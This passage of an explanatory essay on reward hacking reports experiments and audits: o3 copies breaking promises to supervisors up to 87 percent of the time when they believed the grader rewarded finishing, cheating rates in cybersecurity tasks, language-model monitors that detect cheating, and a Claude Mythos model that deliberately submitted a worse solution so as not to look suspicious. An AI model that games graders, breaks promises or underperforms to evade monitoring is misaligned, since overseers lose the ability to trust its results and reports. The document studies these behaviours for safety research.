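A model may also avoid cheating because it expects a grader to penalise it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's behaviour depends on such beliefs. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, used copies of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training.

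They trained two versions of each copy on thousands of invented documents. In one version's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other version's documents reversed the two preferences. They then gave each version a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The late copy broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The same trend appeared, on average, in 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The models' preferences between users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law changed comparatively little, so the models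 didn't simply become more obedient.

This supports the objection that training can teach a model to attend to its score. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that unspoken reasoning about graders increased during the training of Claude Fable 5. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, points out that attending to the grader doesn't imply cheating, or the reverse. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit without thinking about a grader, and a model that follows the grader behaves well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

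The late copy of o3 would look fairly honest on any test that it believed rewarded honesty. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page therefore asks whether visible misbehaviour is falling because models are becoming aligned or because they are getting better at pleasing the grader. Gray Swan's figures are compatible with both explanations. The o3 experiment used unreleased copies of the model from before any safety training, so it can't settle the question for GPT-6.2, a later, publicly released OpenAI model.

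### What the measurer can see

Reported rates of cheating depend heavily on how thoroughly someone looks for it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks, using three versions of the prompt. When the prompt had no instruction against cheating, 37.1 percent of successful attempts involved it. Earlier audits of similar tasks had found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and 3.4 percent of successes. Those audits covered different models, and a share of all logs is bound to be lower than a share of successes, but differences in detection could easily explain much of the gap.

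UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model as a monitor to look for cheating in records of what models thought and did. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks. It found that a language model judge was highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests added little.

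Clear cases may become less common as models improve. Højmark and colleagues describe a Claude Mythos model that had gained access to the correct answers but deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one.

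### When each argument holds

For a search that uses whatever scores best, the effect of better search depends on the scores and on the difficulty of the task:

| Situation | Likely effect of better search |
|---|---|
| An exploit scores higher than any intended solution | More exploits, possibly all at once, when the search becomes able to reach it |
| The two score the same | Fewer exploits if the search improves faster at the task than at cheating, otherwise more |
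| Every exploit scores lower than the intended solution | Fewer exploits, provided the search doesn't lock in to one before finding something better |
| The intended solution is impossible or out of reach | More exploits, because nothing else can succeed |

A language model that is inclined not to cheat can do better than the table suggests, even when the exploit scores higher. For this to last through further training, the model has to decline exploits so consistently that training has almost no lapses to reinforce. It also has to decline them when it believes the grader would reward them, which the late copy of o3 failed to do.
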